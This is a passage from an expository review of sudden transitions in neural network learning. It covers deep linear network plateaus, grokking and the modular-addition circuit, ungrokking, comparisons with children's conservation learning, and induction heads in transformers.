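A network with a single layer of weights instead follows db/dt = (s − b)/T, where *b* is how far it has learned the distinction. The right-hand side is not multiplied by *b*, so a small *b* does not slow learning, which is fastest at the beginning and has no initial plateau.

| Layers of weights | Strength *s* | Starting value | Halfway point | Rise from 10% to 90% |
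|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 | 0.001 | 1.33T | 0.73T |
| Two | 1 | 0.001 | 3.45T | 2.2T |
| Two | 1 | 0.000001 | 6.9T | 2.2T |
| One | Any | Close to 0 | 0.69T | 2.2T |

For a distinction of strength 1, the rise takes exactly as long with two layers as with one. The second layer only adds a wait beforehand, which makes the rise look sudden by comparison. Making the starting value a thousand times smaller doubles the wait and leaves the rise unchanged. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the same pattern at later plateaus, where the wait grows with the logarithm of 1 over the starting size, but the move to the next plateau takes roughly constant time.

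Saxe and colleagues prove that the share of training taken up by the rise approaches zero as the starting value does. But the share shrinks slowly. With *s* = 1 and a start of 0.001, the rise takes nearly half of the time the network needs to reach 90%. With a start of 0.000001, it still takes about a quarter, and reducing it to a tenth would require a start of about 10⁻¹⁸. Two linear layers therefore explain the plateau, but at ordinary starting values they don't produce a very abrupt rise.

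Smaller training steps slow learning without changing the shape of the curve. Halving the step size doubles *T*, so the wait and the rise both take twice as long. If *T* is 1,000 steps and *s* is 1, no single step changes *a* by more than 0.0005, yet learning as a whole can still look like a stage transition.

The timing is also predictable. Anyone who knows *s*, *T* and the starting value can calculate the halfway point before training begins. An observer who doesn't know them could measure *a* during the plateau, when it grows by a nearly constant factor in each interval *T*. With *s* = 1, it goes from 0.001 to about 0.007 after one *T* and 0.05 after two. This growth is almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the observer could extend the line to estimate when the rise will come. A test that only marked answers right or wrong might show no progress in this period.

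At *a* = 0 the network is at a saddle, a point where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss falls in some directions, like a mountain pass. From any positive starting value of *a*, training eventually moves the network away from the saddle, and this takes longer the closer the start is to zero. Unlike the cusp model, this account doesn't require a resting state to disappear.

### Broad distinctions before narrow ones

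Because stronger distinctions have shorter waits, the network learns what all four items share, then separates animals from plants, and only later separates the canary from the salmon. This is called progressive differentiation. Saxe and colleagues also calculated how the network would extend a new fact about one item to the others. If it learns something new about the canary by adjusting only the weights from the hidden units to that new property, it will apply the fact to other items to the extent that their hidden activity resembles the canary's. Their formulas give these values for the grid if each distinction is complete before the next begins:

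| Latest distinction learned | "Can fly": canary | "Can fly": salmon | "Can fly": oak | New canary fact applied to salmon | New canary fact applied to oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal or plant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The network's estimate that salmon can fly rises before it falls, although no example showed a flying salmon. Until the network can tell salmon from animals that fly, it predicts the average for animals for both. Its total error never increases, because learning about animals in general improves more predictions than it worsens. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones, which children cannot have learned from observation. A single-layer network learns all the distinctions together and never makes this kind of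 error.

The same order of learning holds beyond these four items. Saxe and colleagues generated data in which properties pass down a family tree, with a small chance of changing at each branch. They proved that the broader divisions in such data are always stronger, so a two-layer network learns them first. Rogers and McClelland had already seen this order when they simulated a more complicated, nonlinear network, but they could not say which features of the data produced it.

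The comparison with children is only qualitative. Children tend to learn names at a middle level, such as "bird", more quickly than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues can reproduce this advantage only by assuming a different pattern of similarity between the items. To predict when a child will learn a distinction, researchers would have to measure its strength in the child's own experience rather than in the grid of living things.

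### A hidden cue that some people and networks discover

Adults sometimes improve suddenly at a task when they notice something that was visible all along. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this requires a special process of insight. In the experiment, 99 adults watched clouds of moving dots, pressed one of two keys, and learned from feedback that the correct key depended on the direction of movement. In the hardest trials only 5% of the dots moved together, and people were right about 60% of the time. The colour of the dots was random for the first 400 trials. After that it matched the correct key every time, but nobody told the participants.

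Anyone who noticed the colour could easily answer even the hardest trials. The researchers fitted an S-curve to each person's accuracy on those trials. They counted a switch as sudden if the curve was steeper than anyone's in a control group of 20, for whom the colour stayed random. Of the 99 people, 49 switched suddenly, on average 130 trials after colour became useful. Their accuracy rose from 62% just before the switch to 83% just after it, and 39 of the 49 later said they had used colour. *Spontaneous discovery of novel task solutions in children* describes a similar experiment, in which 7 of 22 children and 7 of 21 young adults came to use a hidden colour cue. The proportions are almost the same, but the groups are too small to rule out a real difference between children and adults.

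Löwe and colleagues then gave the task to 99 very small networks. Each network received one number for motion and one for colour, multiplied each by a weight *w* and a "gate" *g*, and added the results. Colour therefore affected the answer through the product *gw*, just as a distinction in the linear network depends on *cd*. Training added random noise to every update and used regularisation, a penalty that pushed the gates towards zero. Forty-six of the 99 networks switched suddenly, after an average of 175 trials, although the learning rule and step size never changed.

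The penalty and the noise together explain which networks switched. While colour was random, the penalty kept the colour gate almost shut. With the gate shut, the colour weight had no effect on the answers, so the noise could still move it. By the time colour became useful, the weight averaged 1.2 in the networks that would later switch suddenly and 0.4 in the others.

That difference matters because the pull on the gate is the colour input times the weight times the error, while the penalty pulls back with a constant 0.07. The colour input was about 0.22, so with an error of 0.5, a weight of 1.2 produces a pull of 0.13, which is enough to open the gate. A weight of 0.4 produces only 0.04, so the gate stays shut unless noise changes the balance. Once the gate starts to open, the weight grows faster, which in turn makes the gate open faster.

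Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge". That seems too strong for the period before colour became useful, when there was nothing about colour to know and the larger weight was a chance advantage. Still, the colour weights could have been used to predict fairly well which networks would switch. Accuracy was a poorer guide, since the future switchers did slightly worse than the others on the hardest trials. To test whether the weights mattered, the researchers gave a new set of 99 networks the average weights of those that had switched. The share with a sudden switch rose from 46.5% to 70.7%, so the weights contribute to the switch but don't fully determine it.

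Without noise in the updates, no network switched suddenly, and with enough noise all of them did. A stronger penalty made sudden switches rarer and later. The researchers also tried a penalty on the square of the gates, which weakens as a gate approaches zero, and no penalty at all. Those networks started to use colour sooner and did better on the task overall, but their delays varied less widely than people's, and sudden switching was no longer limited to some of them. Of 99 larger networks with 48 hidden units and the original penalty, 18 switched suddenly.

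The close match between 49 people and 46 networks is weak evidence that brains work this way, because the share of sudden switches depends so much on the noise and the penalty. The researchers also tuned the learning rate to match people's average speed and excluded 96 people who did not learn the motion rule well enough. The experiment does show that a gradual learning rule can produce sudden, delayed switches in some learners and not others, without a separate mechanism for insight. An important difference from conservation is that the useful cue in the experiment appeared partway through, whereas pouring leaves the amount of liquid unchanged throughout childhood.

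### What linear theory leaves out

A linear network cannot learn many simple rules. For example, it cannot learn to answer "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, because no weighted sum of the two switches separates those cases from the rest. The S-shaped solution also requires weights that start small and roughly equal in the two layers, and distinctions that don't interfere with one another. The solution does not describe a network that already has substantial knowledge when learning begins, as Saxe and colleagues point out, and a six-year-old facing Piaget's glasses already knows a lot.

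In 2013, Saxe and colleagues compared the learning curves predicted by their solution with those of a nonlinear network that learned 1,000 properties of 32 items. The predictions were reasonably close, but they warned that the agreement probably depended on the problem. Later theorists have tried to explain plateaus in nonlinear networks directly.

The fullest account so far, in *Alternating Gradient Flows* by Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), covers networks with two layers of weights. Every hidden unit starts "dormant", meaning that its weights are close to zero. During a plateau, each dormant unit's weights slowly grow and shift towards the pattern that best matches the network's remaining error. The first unit whose weights reach a certain size becomes active, and the loss drops. The active units then settle, which leaves a new error for the other dormant units to match. Kunin and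 colleagues thus show how a network of fixed size can behave as if it were adding units one at a time, which Shultz's networks actually did.

Their method predicts the order, timing and size of the drops. They tested it on a nonlinear network that added numbers wrapping round at 20, with each number represented by a mixture of three waves of sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the largest wave first and the smallest last. According to the theory, each drop in loss is proportional to the square of the wave's size, so each drop should be four times as large as the next. The minimum wait is inversely proportional to the cube of the size, so a wave half as large has a minimum wait eight times as long, other things being equal. The predictions closely matched the simulation. However, the network trained on all 400 possible sums, so the result does not explain generalisation to unseen problems.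 Kunin and colleagues' proof that their method converges to the true course of learning also covers only one simple kind of linear network.

The linear equations can also be useful beyond linear networks. *Position* (2025) describes a model with the same S-shaped curves, in which a network first learns the skills it practises most often. After being calibrated on only the first skill, the model accurately predicted when later skills would emerge in a nonlinear network with two layers of weights. Each skill was a parity problem, deciding whether an odd or even number of certain inputs were on. The model is given these skills ready-made, so it can predict when they will appear but does not explain how a network constructs them.

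Deeper networks are harder to analyse. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that earlier theories of plateaus in deep nonlinear networks relied on an equivalence to linear ones. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculated how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth nonlinear units. Its length depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total number of layers. If the starting size of those weights falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the plateau stays about the same length with one such layer and roughly doubles with two, as in the linear network. It becomes about ten times as long with three and about a hundred times as long with four. A deep network can therefore have a very long plateau without the extremely small starting weights that two such layers would need.

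The wait is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear relation between the inputs and the correct answers, which corresponds to *s*. To test their formula, Rawal and DeWeese measured the wait at one starting size, used it to set the formula's one unknown constant, and predicted the waits at other starting sizes. The predictions were close for networks with one to six small layers. However, they used the longest wait, from the smallest starting size, to predict shorter ones, whereas a forecaster would usually need to predict a longer wait from shorter ones.

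Their theory does not apply when the linear relation is zero, as in the two-switch problem when all four combinations are equally common. In the living-things example, each distinction had its own rise, but Rawal and DeWeese found that a nonlinear network with a single output starts to learn several features together as it leaves the first plateau. One jump in performance may therefore reflect several things the network has learned. Later plateaus are less well understood, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a theory of the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

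A network's performance on new data can also get worse after a flat stretch. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), a small nonlinear network learned from 100 examples over two million steps. It left an early plateau, approached the best available solution and changed very little for a long time. Then it moved to a solution that fitted the training examples more closely but did worse on new data. When the training answers contained random errors, the training loss was flat near the best solution, so nobody could have predicted the decline from the loss.

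## Grokking: generalisation long after memorisation

After a network has fitted its training examples, its performance on new data can stay flat for a long time and then improve greatly. Power and colleagues named this grokking. Their network, trained on part of a division table, fitted its examples by about 1,000 steps but needed close to 1,000,000 to solve the rest of the table. For nearly all of that time, its training score did not indicate that it would improve on new data.

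### What makes the gap long or short

Power and colleagues chose the settings of that run to show how late generalisation can begin. They left out weight decay, which most of their other runs used and which steadily pulls every weight towards zero. At their usual settings, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that the training examples did nothing to maintain would halve in about 700 steps. On another task, combining two rearrangements of five objects, networks with weight decay needed less than half as much data to generalise as they did with most of the other changes the researchers tried.

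The gap also depends on the amount of data, and is longest when the network has barely enough to generalise at all. When the training examples covered 25 to 30% of the table for the rearrangement task, removing another 1% of the table raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At 45% for each 1%, removing 5% would make the wait more than six times as long. The time needed to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, the scores on the training examples and new problems rose nearly together.

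In the division run, accuracy on new problems stayed near chance until about step 100,000, but the loss on those problems had been rising since about step 100 as the network assigned higher probability to its wrong answers.

### How the network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on the same 30% of them, about 3,830, at every step. It fitted these quickly and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

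Suppose the problem is 70 + 80. The ordinary sum is 150, and subtracting 113 leaves 37. The network computes this by turning numbers into rotations, like a dial whose hand moves 14/113 of a turn for every unit. The number 70 moves the hand 980/113 of a turn, which is eight full turns and another 76/113. The number 80 moves it nine full turns and another 103/113. The leftovers add up to 179/113, so the hand ends up 66/113 of a turn from the top, which is also where the number 37 would leave it. Full turns don't change where the hand points, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113.

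The network represents each position of the hand by its cosine and sine. If *x* and *y* are the angles for the two numbers, it combines them with the identities taught in school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then scores every possible answer from 0 to 112 by the cosine of the angle between the hand for the sum and the hand for that answer. The score is 1 if the two hands coincide and lower otherwise. One dial isn't enough, because the hand for 45 stops only 1/113 of a turn from the hand for 37. The network therefore adds up the scores from five dials with different speeds, which the researchers call key frequencies. This table counts the five equally, although the network weights them unevenly.

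| Answer | Dial 14 | Dial 35 | Dial 41 | Dial 42 | Dial 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. This is strong evidence that the trained network adds in this way, although nobody programmed any trigonometry into it.

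*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same addition task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer multiplies by first converting the problem into addition. When numbers wrap around at 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network can add the exponents on dials like the ones above.

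### Progress that the test score misses

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how much the network depended on them throughout training. They calculated restricted loss by keeping only those frequencies in the output. This loss falls as the trigonometric method improves, even if memorised answers still mask the improvement. They calculated excluded loss by removing the five frequencies and measuring the loss on the training problems. This loss is low while the network relies on memory and rises as the network comes to depend on the trigonometric method.

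| Period | Epochs | Loss on new problems | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one computation. The circuit for adding by rotation formed during 8,000 epochs in which the test score hardly changed. The score jumped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

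Gradual growth can produce a jump like this because the network's answer is whichever number has the highest score. Suppose that, on a new problem, the memorising part gives a wrong answer 10 points, while the rotation circuit gives the right answer 4 points, then 8, then 12. The network's answer becomes right only when the circuit's score reaches 12. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, tracked the two parts in their own training run. The general circuit's score for the correct answer had overtaken the memorising part's by step 1,500. The loss on new problems began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. Their method tends to overestimate the general circuit, so it may have overtaken the memorising part later than measured.

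The behaviour of these networks changed suddenly, although most of the underlying change was gradual. It is less clear whether anyone could have predicted the jump. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, so an observer at epoch 5,000 would not have known which ones to keep. They also measured how far the network had concentrated on a few frequencies, which did not require knowing them in advance, but this measure rose sharply only during cleanup. They acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

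The measures also don't transfer easily to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposed two more, and found that one tracks progress well for addition and the other for multiplication. Researchers who analysed multiplication using the frequencies suited to addition saw no simple pattern, which *The Discrete-Log Clock* attributes to the choice of frequencies. Researchers can miss a precursor if they don't know what kind of solution to look for, so others have sought warning signs that don't require this knowledge.

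### Why the general solution wins

The network already answers its training problems perfectly when cleanup begins, so it isn't obvious why training would replace one correct method with another. Varma and colleagues argue that training favours confident correct answers, which usually require large weights, while weight decay penalises large weights. The method that produces the same confidence with smaller weights therefore gradually takes over.

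A network that memorises has to store each example, so it needs larger weights as the data grows, whereas the rotation method needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by comparing networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorised, with networks that relied almost entirely on rotation. As the data grew, only the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence. Above some critical amount of data, the general method therefore needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

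The general method must also be slower to learn, or there would be no delay. In a simulation with two ready-made methods, Varma and colleagues controlled how fast each one grew by making its strength the product of two weights, as in the deep linear network. The simulation reproduced grokking when the general method was slower to learn but needed a smaller parameter norm to produce the same output. When both methods were equally fast, the loss on new problems fell at once. When the general method needed the larger norm, that loss never fell.

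This explanation depends on weight decay, but the million-step division run had none. The evidence is mixed on whether networks need it for grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on two tasks at once. They generalised after about 98,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1, and never generalised without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suspect that training also tends towards efficient solutions without weight decay, but more weakly.

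Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had earlier focused on the overall size of the weights, called the weight norm. In their account, a network can fit its training examples at any norm above a certain level, but generalises well only near that level. A network that starts with much larger weights quickly finds a solution that fits the examples, and then has to wait for weight decay to shrink it. If it starts at norm w₀, the good level is w_c and the strength of the decay is γ, the wait is roughly

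t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

For a network that starts at twice the good level, this is about 0.7 units of time when γ is 1 and 23 when γ is 0.03. In a small test network, the time to generalise was indeed inversely proportional to γ, while the time to fit the examples did not depend on γ.

The same idea helps to explain why grokking is rare in ordinary training, where data are plentiful and the initial weights are not too large. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on handwritten digits by using only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and enlarging the initial weights. They found weaker grokking on film reviews and molecules. They also almost eliminated the delay in an arithmetic task by keeping the norm of the weights small.

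Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) reported a counterexample in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a small network without weight decay on addition that wraps around at 23. It generalised late even though its weight norm was increasing. They propose that the network at first barely changes its features, the quantities its hidden units compute, and fits the examples by recombining them. Researchers call this lazy training. Later the features change, and the network finds a solution that also works on new problems.

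Kumar and colleagues tested this by multiplying the network's output by a number α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the examples, so the features stay almost fixed for longer. Raising α lengthened the delay and lowering it made the delay disappear, including in a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues studied. On handwritten digits, they removed the delay without changing the initial weight norm, which is good evidence that large initial weights matter mainly because they make training lazy. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two accounts. In this combined account, the network quickly reaches a solution with nearly fixed features, then drifts slowly through other solutions that fit equally well, towards one with a smaller norm.

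### A case where the delay can be calculated

In a simpler model, fitting the examples, learning the useful feature and generalising can happen separately. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) gave a model examples that each contained one weak clue that always indicates the right answer and hundreds of irrelevant random numbers. With 400 examples and 360 random numbers per example, the model can quickly get most of the training answers right by exploiting coincidences in the random numbers. The clue's influence depends on the product of two weights, so it follows the S-shaped curve of the deep linear network.

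Let θ be the clue's contribution to the model's answer, where 0 means none and 1 means that the clue does all the work. In the absence of weight decay, and once the random numbers have had their quick effect, the theory predicts an accuracy on new examples of about

Φ( θ / ((1 − θ) √(γ/(1 − γ))) )

Here γ is the number of random features divided by the number of examples, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x.

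| Clue's contribution θ | Accuracy with 360 random numbers | Accuracy with 395 random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 54% |
| 0.83 | 95% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 84% |

A model with 395 random numbers can have learned most of what it needs and still do badly on new examples, because the coincidences keep interfering. Anyone who used accuracy to judge when it learned the clue would choose too late a date.

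The wait is proportional to 1/(2(1 − γ)ε), where ε is the strength of the clue, so a clue a tenth as strong takes ten times as long to learn. The wait also grows with the logarithm of 1 over the starting value of θ. In simulations, the predicted times matched the observed ones. Weight decay was unnecessary, and too much of it kept the model from ever reaching 95% accuracy. However, the delay is much easier to predict when the researcher already knows what there is to discover. This model is given the useful clue, whereas the transformer had to construct its rotations from arbitrary symbols.

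Simpler learners also show this delay. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that it occurs in ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs with a penalty on large weights, and that suitable settings can lengthen or remove the delay. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in several statistical methods other than neural networks. A late improvement on new problems therefore does not, on its own, show that a learner has formed a concept.

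In all of these explanations, a network quickly learns a solution that fits the training examples and more slowly learns one that also works on new ones. The explanations differ on why the second solution takes longer to learn and why the network eventually relies on it. The experiments with α and weight decay suggest that both the delay and the eventual switch can have more than one cause. Researchers may therefore need different measurements to predict when two networks will generalise, even if the networks have the same learning curve.

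### Ungrokking and the search for hysteresis

If memorisation is more efficient than generalisation when data is scarce, a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising when researchers remove most of its training examples. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, which they called ungrokking, and then observed it. They trained networks on the full addition table, then continued training on a small part of it. Below a certain number of examples, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining training examples stayed perfect. The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference to this threshold, as they had also predicted.

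*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that many researchers now describe grokking as a phase transition. Ungrokking fits that term, since a small change in the amount of data can produce a large change in how the network eventually behaves. To show hysteresis, the network would also have to return to memorisation at a smaller amount of data than it needed to generalise.

Some results point to two different switching points. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy on new sums with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had first generalised on the full table fell to about 70% only when they had 800 to 1,000 examples left. The gap is large and in the direction the cusp model predicts.

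But the networks that started from random weights may have just needed more time. Generalising takes much longer with less data, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of their unfinished runs would have generalised eventually. At the same amount of data, those networks also ended with a higher training loss than networks that had already generalised, so they had not found the best solution available. This would be hysteresis only if they were stuck at a worse solution, rather than moving slowly towards a better one.

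Intermediate results are another problem for the cusp model. Under that model, no system should rest at an intermediate value in the region where a jump is possible. Yet of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended at an intermediate accuracy, and others stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs. One run with 1,532 examples remained at about 55% for 10 million epochs before it rose to 100%. The researchers also looked closely at final accuracy after ungrokking and found that it changed smoothly with the amount of data.

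The test used on children also differed from ungrokking, which involves changing the training examples and retraining the network for thousands of steps. Van der Maas and Molenaar lengthened and shortened a clay sausage within a few minutes, while what the child knew about clay presumably stayed much the same. A closer equivalent would be to remove examples from one network's training set a few at a time until the network fails, then put them back at the same rate, training after each change until performance settles. If the network recovered only with more examples than it had when it failed, and longer training did not close the gap, that would be hysteresis.

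Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) go further in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* and propose that hysteresis causes grokking. They used a linear network with three layers of weights and data that contained two patterns. Under a strong penalty on large weights, the network ignores the weaker pattern. When the penalty is lower, using both patterns becomes the better solution, but the network can still get stuck ignoring the weaker one. When the researchers started a network in that state, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs, until random noise in the training steps pushed it out.

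That is a clear case of two valleys with a hill between them. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary grokking, because a network with ordinary random starting weights found the better solution in about 10 epochs. The usual gap between training examples and new ones appeared only when Ersoy and Wiesner also cut the training set to 25 examples.

### Does it happen in language models?

Language models rarely train under the conditions that produce grokking. They process an enormous amount of text, most of it only about once, so they have little opportunity to memorise a small set of examples and then keep training on it. Researchers who look for grokking in language models have to redefine both memorisation and generalisation.

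Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they gave each copy extra training in following instructions and tested it on mathematics, programming and general questions. Different groups of text reached a low loss at different times, and performance on related test questions rose later, so the whole model never switched from memorising to generalising at once. The delays were longer for mathematics and programming.

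Accuracy in these groups rises sharply partly because of how the researchers formed them. They grouped test questions by the point at which the model's answers became consistently correct, so accuracy in each group had to rise by that point. Ten copies also show only roughly how abrupt a change was. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a low loss on text the model has read once, or not yet read, may itself be a sign of generalisation.

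Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the extra training could have affected those results, and that there was no separate set of unseen test examples. They trained much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million weights, and tested their grammar every 100 steps for the first 2,000 steps of training. Each test item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model had to give the grammatical one a higher probability. They separated items whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose key phrase did not.

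For five kinds of grammatical rule, the models reached 80% accuracy on phrases in the training text before they did on phrases that weren't in it. The lag was longer than in most random divisions of the same items. But the researchers had first excluded kinds of rule that the models learned too early or not well enough, and then dropped a sixth kind because it showed no lag. Phrases in the training text probably also contain words that are more common, which could make them easier too.

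The evidence so far supports a lag, in some skills, between learning familiar material and generalising to unfamiliar material, but not the long period of perfect memory and failed generalisation that made grokking famous. Even on arithmetic, longer training doesn't guarantee a jump in generalisation. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that a transformer trained for 1.5 million steps solved about 98% of familiar kinds of addition and subtraction problems, but none of the held-out kinds.

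### Piaget's intermediate children

*Learning concepts is dirty work*, written by a teacher, relates grokking to the children in Piaget's middle group, who compare the height and width of the glasses but don't yet realise that pouring cannot change the amount. The teacher finds it remarkable that children reason in such a complicated way about a question that seems to need no calculation, and concludes that they construct the concept through long, hard work.

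The studies of networks give this comparison some support. The rotation circuit took shape long before the test score rose, and children whose gestures show the width of a glass while they talk about its height likewise know something their answers don't reveal. Some children's scores on the conservation task also rose sharply after a long period of failure, much as networks' scores do.

But grokking begins with near-perfect memory of a small set of problems, and children don't begin learning conservation that way. Nanda and colleagues' network saw the same 3,830 sums, with their answers, about 10,000 times before it generalised. Children see liquid poured in many situations, and hardly anyone tells them afterwards whether the amount has changed. During the flat period, the network got every sum it had practised right, whereas a child who judges by height is wrong about familiar glasses as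 well as new ones.

The child's mistaken rule, "the taller column has more", is also general, because it applies to any two glasses. The child therefore replaces one general rule with another, while the network replaces memorised answers with a rule. McClelland's balance-scale network is a better comparison in this respect, because it answered by the number of weights before it took distance into account. Children's scores fall below chance before they improve, and the division network's loss on new problems rose before it fell, but the children were following a misleading rule while the network was relying on memorised answers.

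The teacher also suggests, as "pure speculation", that children may benefit from a limited memory because it would constantly force them into the grokking phase. Research on networks supports the idea that a learner has more reason to find a general solution when memorising is difficult, but not the idea that a limited memory forces grokking. Grokking differs from other late improvements because the learner first spends a long period answering old problems perfectly and new ones poorly. A learner that cannot memorise its examples should not go through such a period. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay from 99% accuracy on the training problems to 98% on new ones, which cannot be measured for a child who never reaches 99% on the training problems.

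Nanda has cautioned that grokking in neural networks and in people may have little in common beyond the name. People don't usually seem to reach an insight by studying the same examples repeatedly, and they can often relate a new problem to something they already understand, whereas these networks start from random weights. Nanda does see one possible similarity, that a partly correct idea gets reinforced faster as it becomes more useful, which might produce the feeling of sudden understanding.

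Researchers could test the comparison directly by teaching children the correct answers for a few glasses until they made no mistakes, then continuing the same practice while occasionally testing them with new glasses. If the children's learning resembled grokking, they would succeed on the old glasses but fail on the new ones for a long time, then improve on the new ones without being taught any new kind of example.

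## Skills that appear abruptly while a language model trains

Language models seldom have the chance to grok, but some of their skills still appear abruptly. A model can train for thousands of steps without visible progress on a kind of problem and then solve it reliably. Researchers have looked inside models before and after such jumps and found in several cases that the model had begun to attend to the right earlier words.

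### Induction heads

Suppose a model has to continue the text "Mrs Plum met Mr Reed and Mrs". A reader who doesn't know these people would guess "Plum", because it followed "Mrs" earlier. A transformer can do the same with two attention heads in different layers. A head is one of several attention mechanisms that run in parallel in a layer, each with its own weights. The first head attends from each token to the one before it and records which token that was.

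| Position | Token | Mark from the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | None |
| 2 | Plum | Follows "Mrs" |
| 3 | met | Follows "Plum" |
| 4 | Mr | Follows "met" |
| 5 | Reed | Follows "Mr" |
| 6 | and | Follows "Reed" |
| 7 | Mrs | Follows "and" |

At position 7, the second head searches the earlier tokens for the mark "follows Mrs". It finds it on "Plum", attends to that token and raises the probability that "Plum" comes next. Researchers call the second head an induction head. It has to be in a later layer than the first head because the marks don't exist until the first head has run.

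*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time, and makes the model more likely to predict it. Memorised word pairs don't help with random tokens, so a head that passes this test has a general rule for copying.

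The researchers followed 34 transformers through one training run each. They measured in-context learning, which is the use of earlier text to improve later predictions without changing the weights. Their measure was the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as high a probability at the later position as at the earlier one. The difference then stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training in both small and large models.

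Induction heads formed in the same window. For large models the window covers 1 to 2% of training, so the change is brief even on a linear time axis, unlike the rise in the original grokking experiment. The change also produced a visible bump in the overall loss. Most new skills don't, because the loss averages over so many tokens.

Some predictions got worse in this window. Olsson and colleagues tested the models on the opening of a Harry Potter novel. The models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until that point in the text. Children who move from Rule I to Rule III on the balance scale likewise start to fail some problems they used to get right.

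Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other, so the researchers tested the link in two ways. They changed the architecture so that each head could match against a blend of a token and its predecessor, which makes the first of the two heads unnecessary. One-layer models normally never develop much in-context learning, but with this change they did, and deeper models developed it earlier. The researchers also removed individual heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

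The evidence for large models is weaker. The researchers did not remove heads from their largest models and had only about 15 saved copies of each. They point out that a large model might learn many ways to combine heads across layers during this window, of which induction is only one.

### Attention to grammar, then grammar

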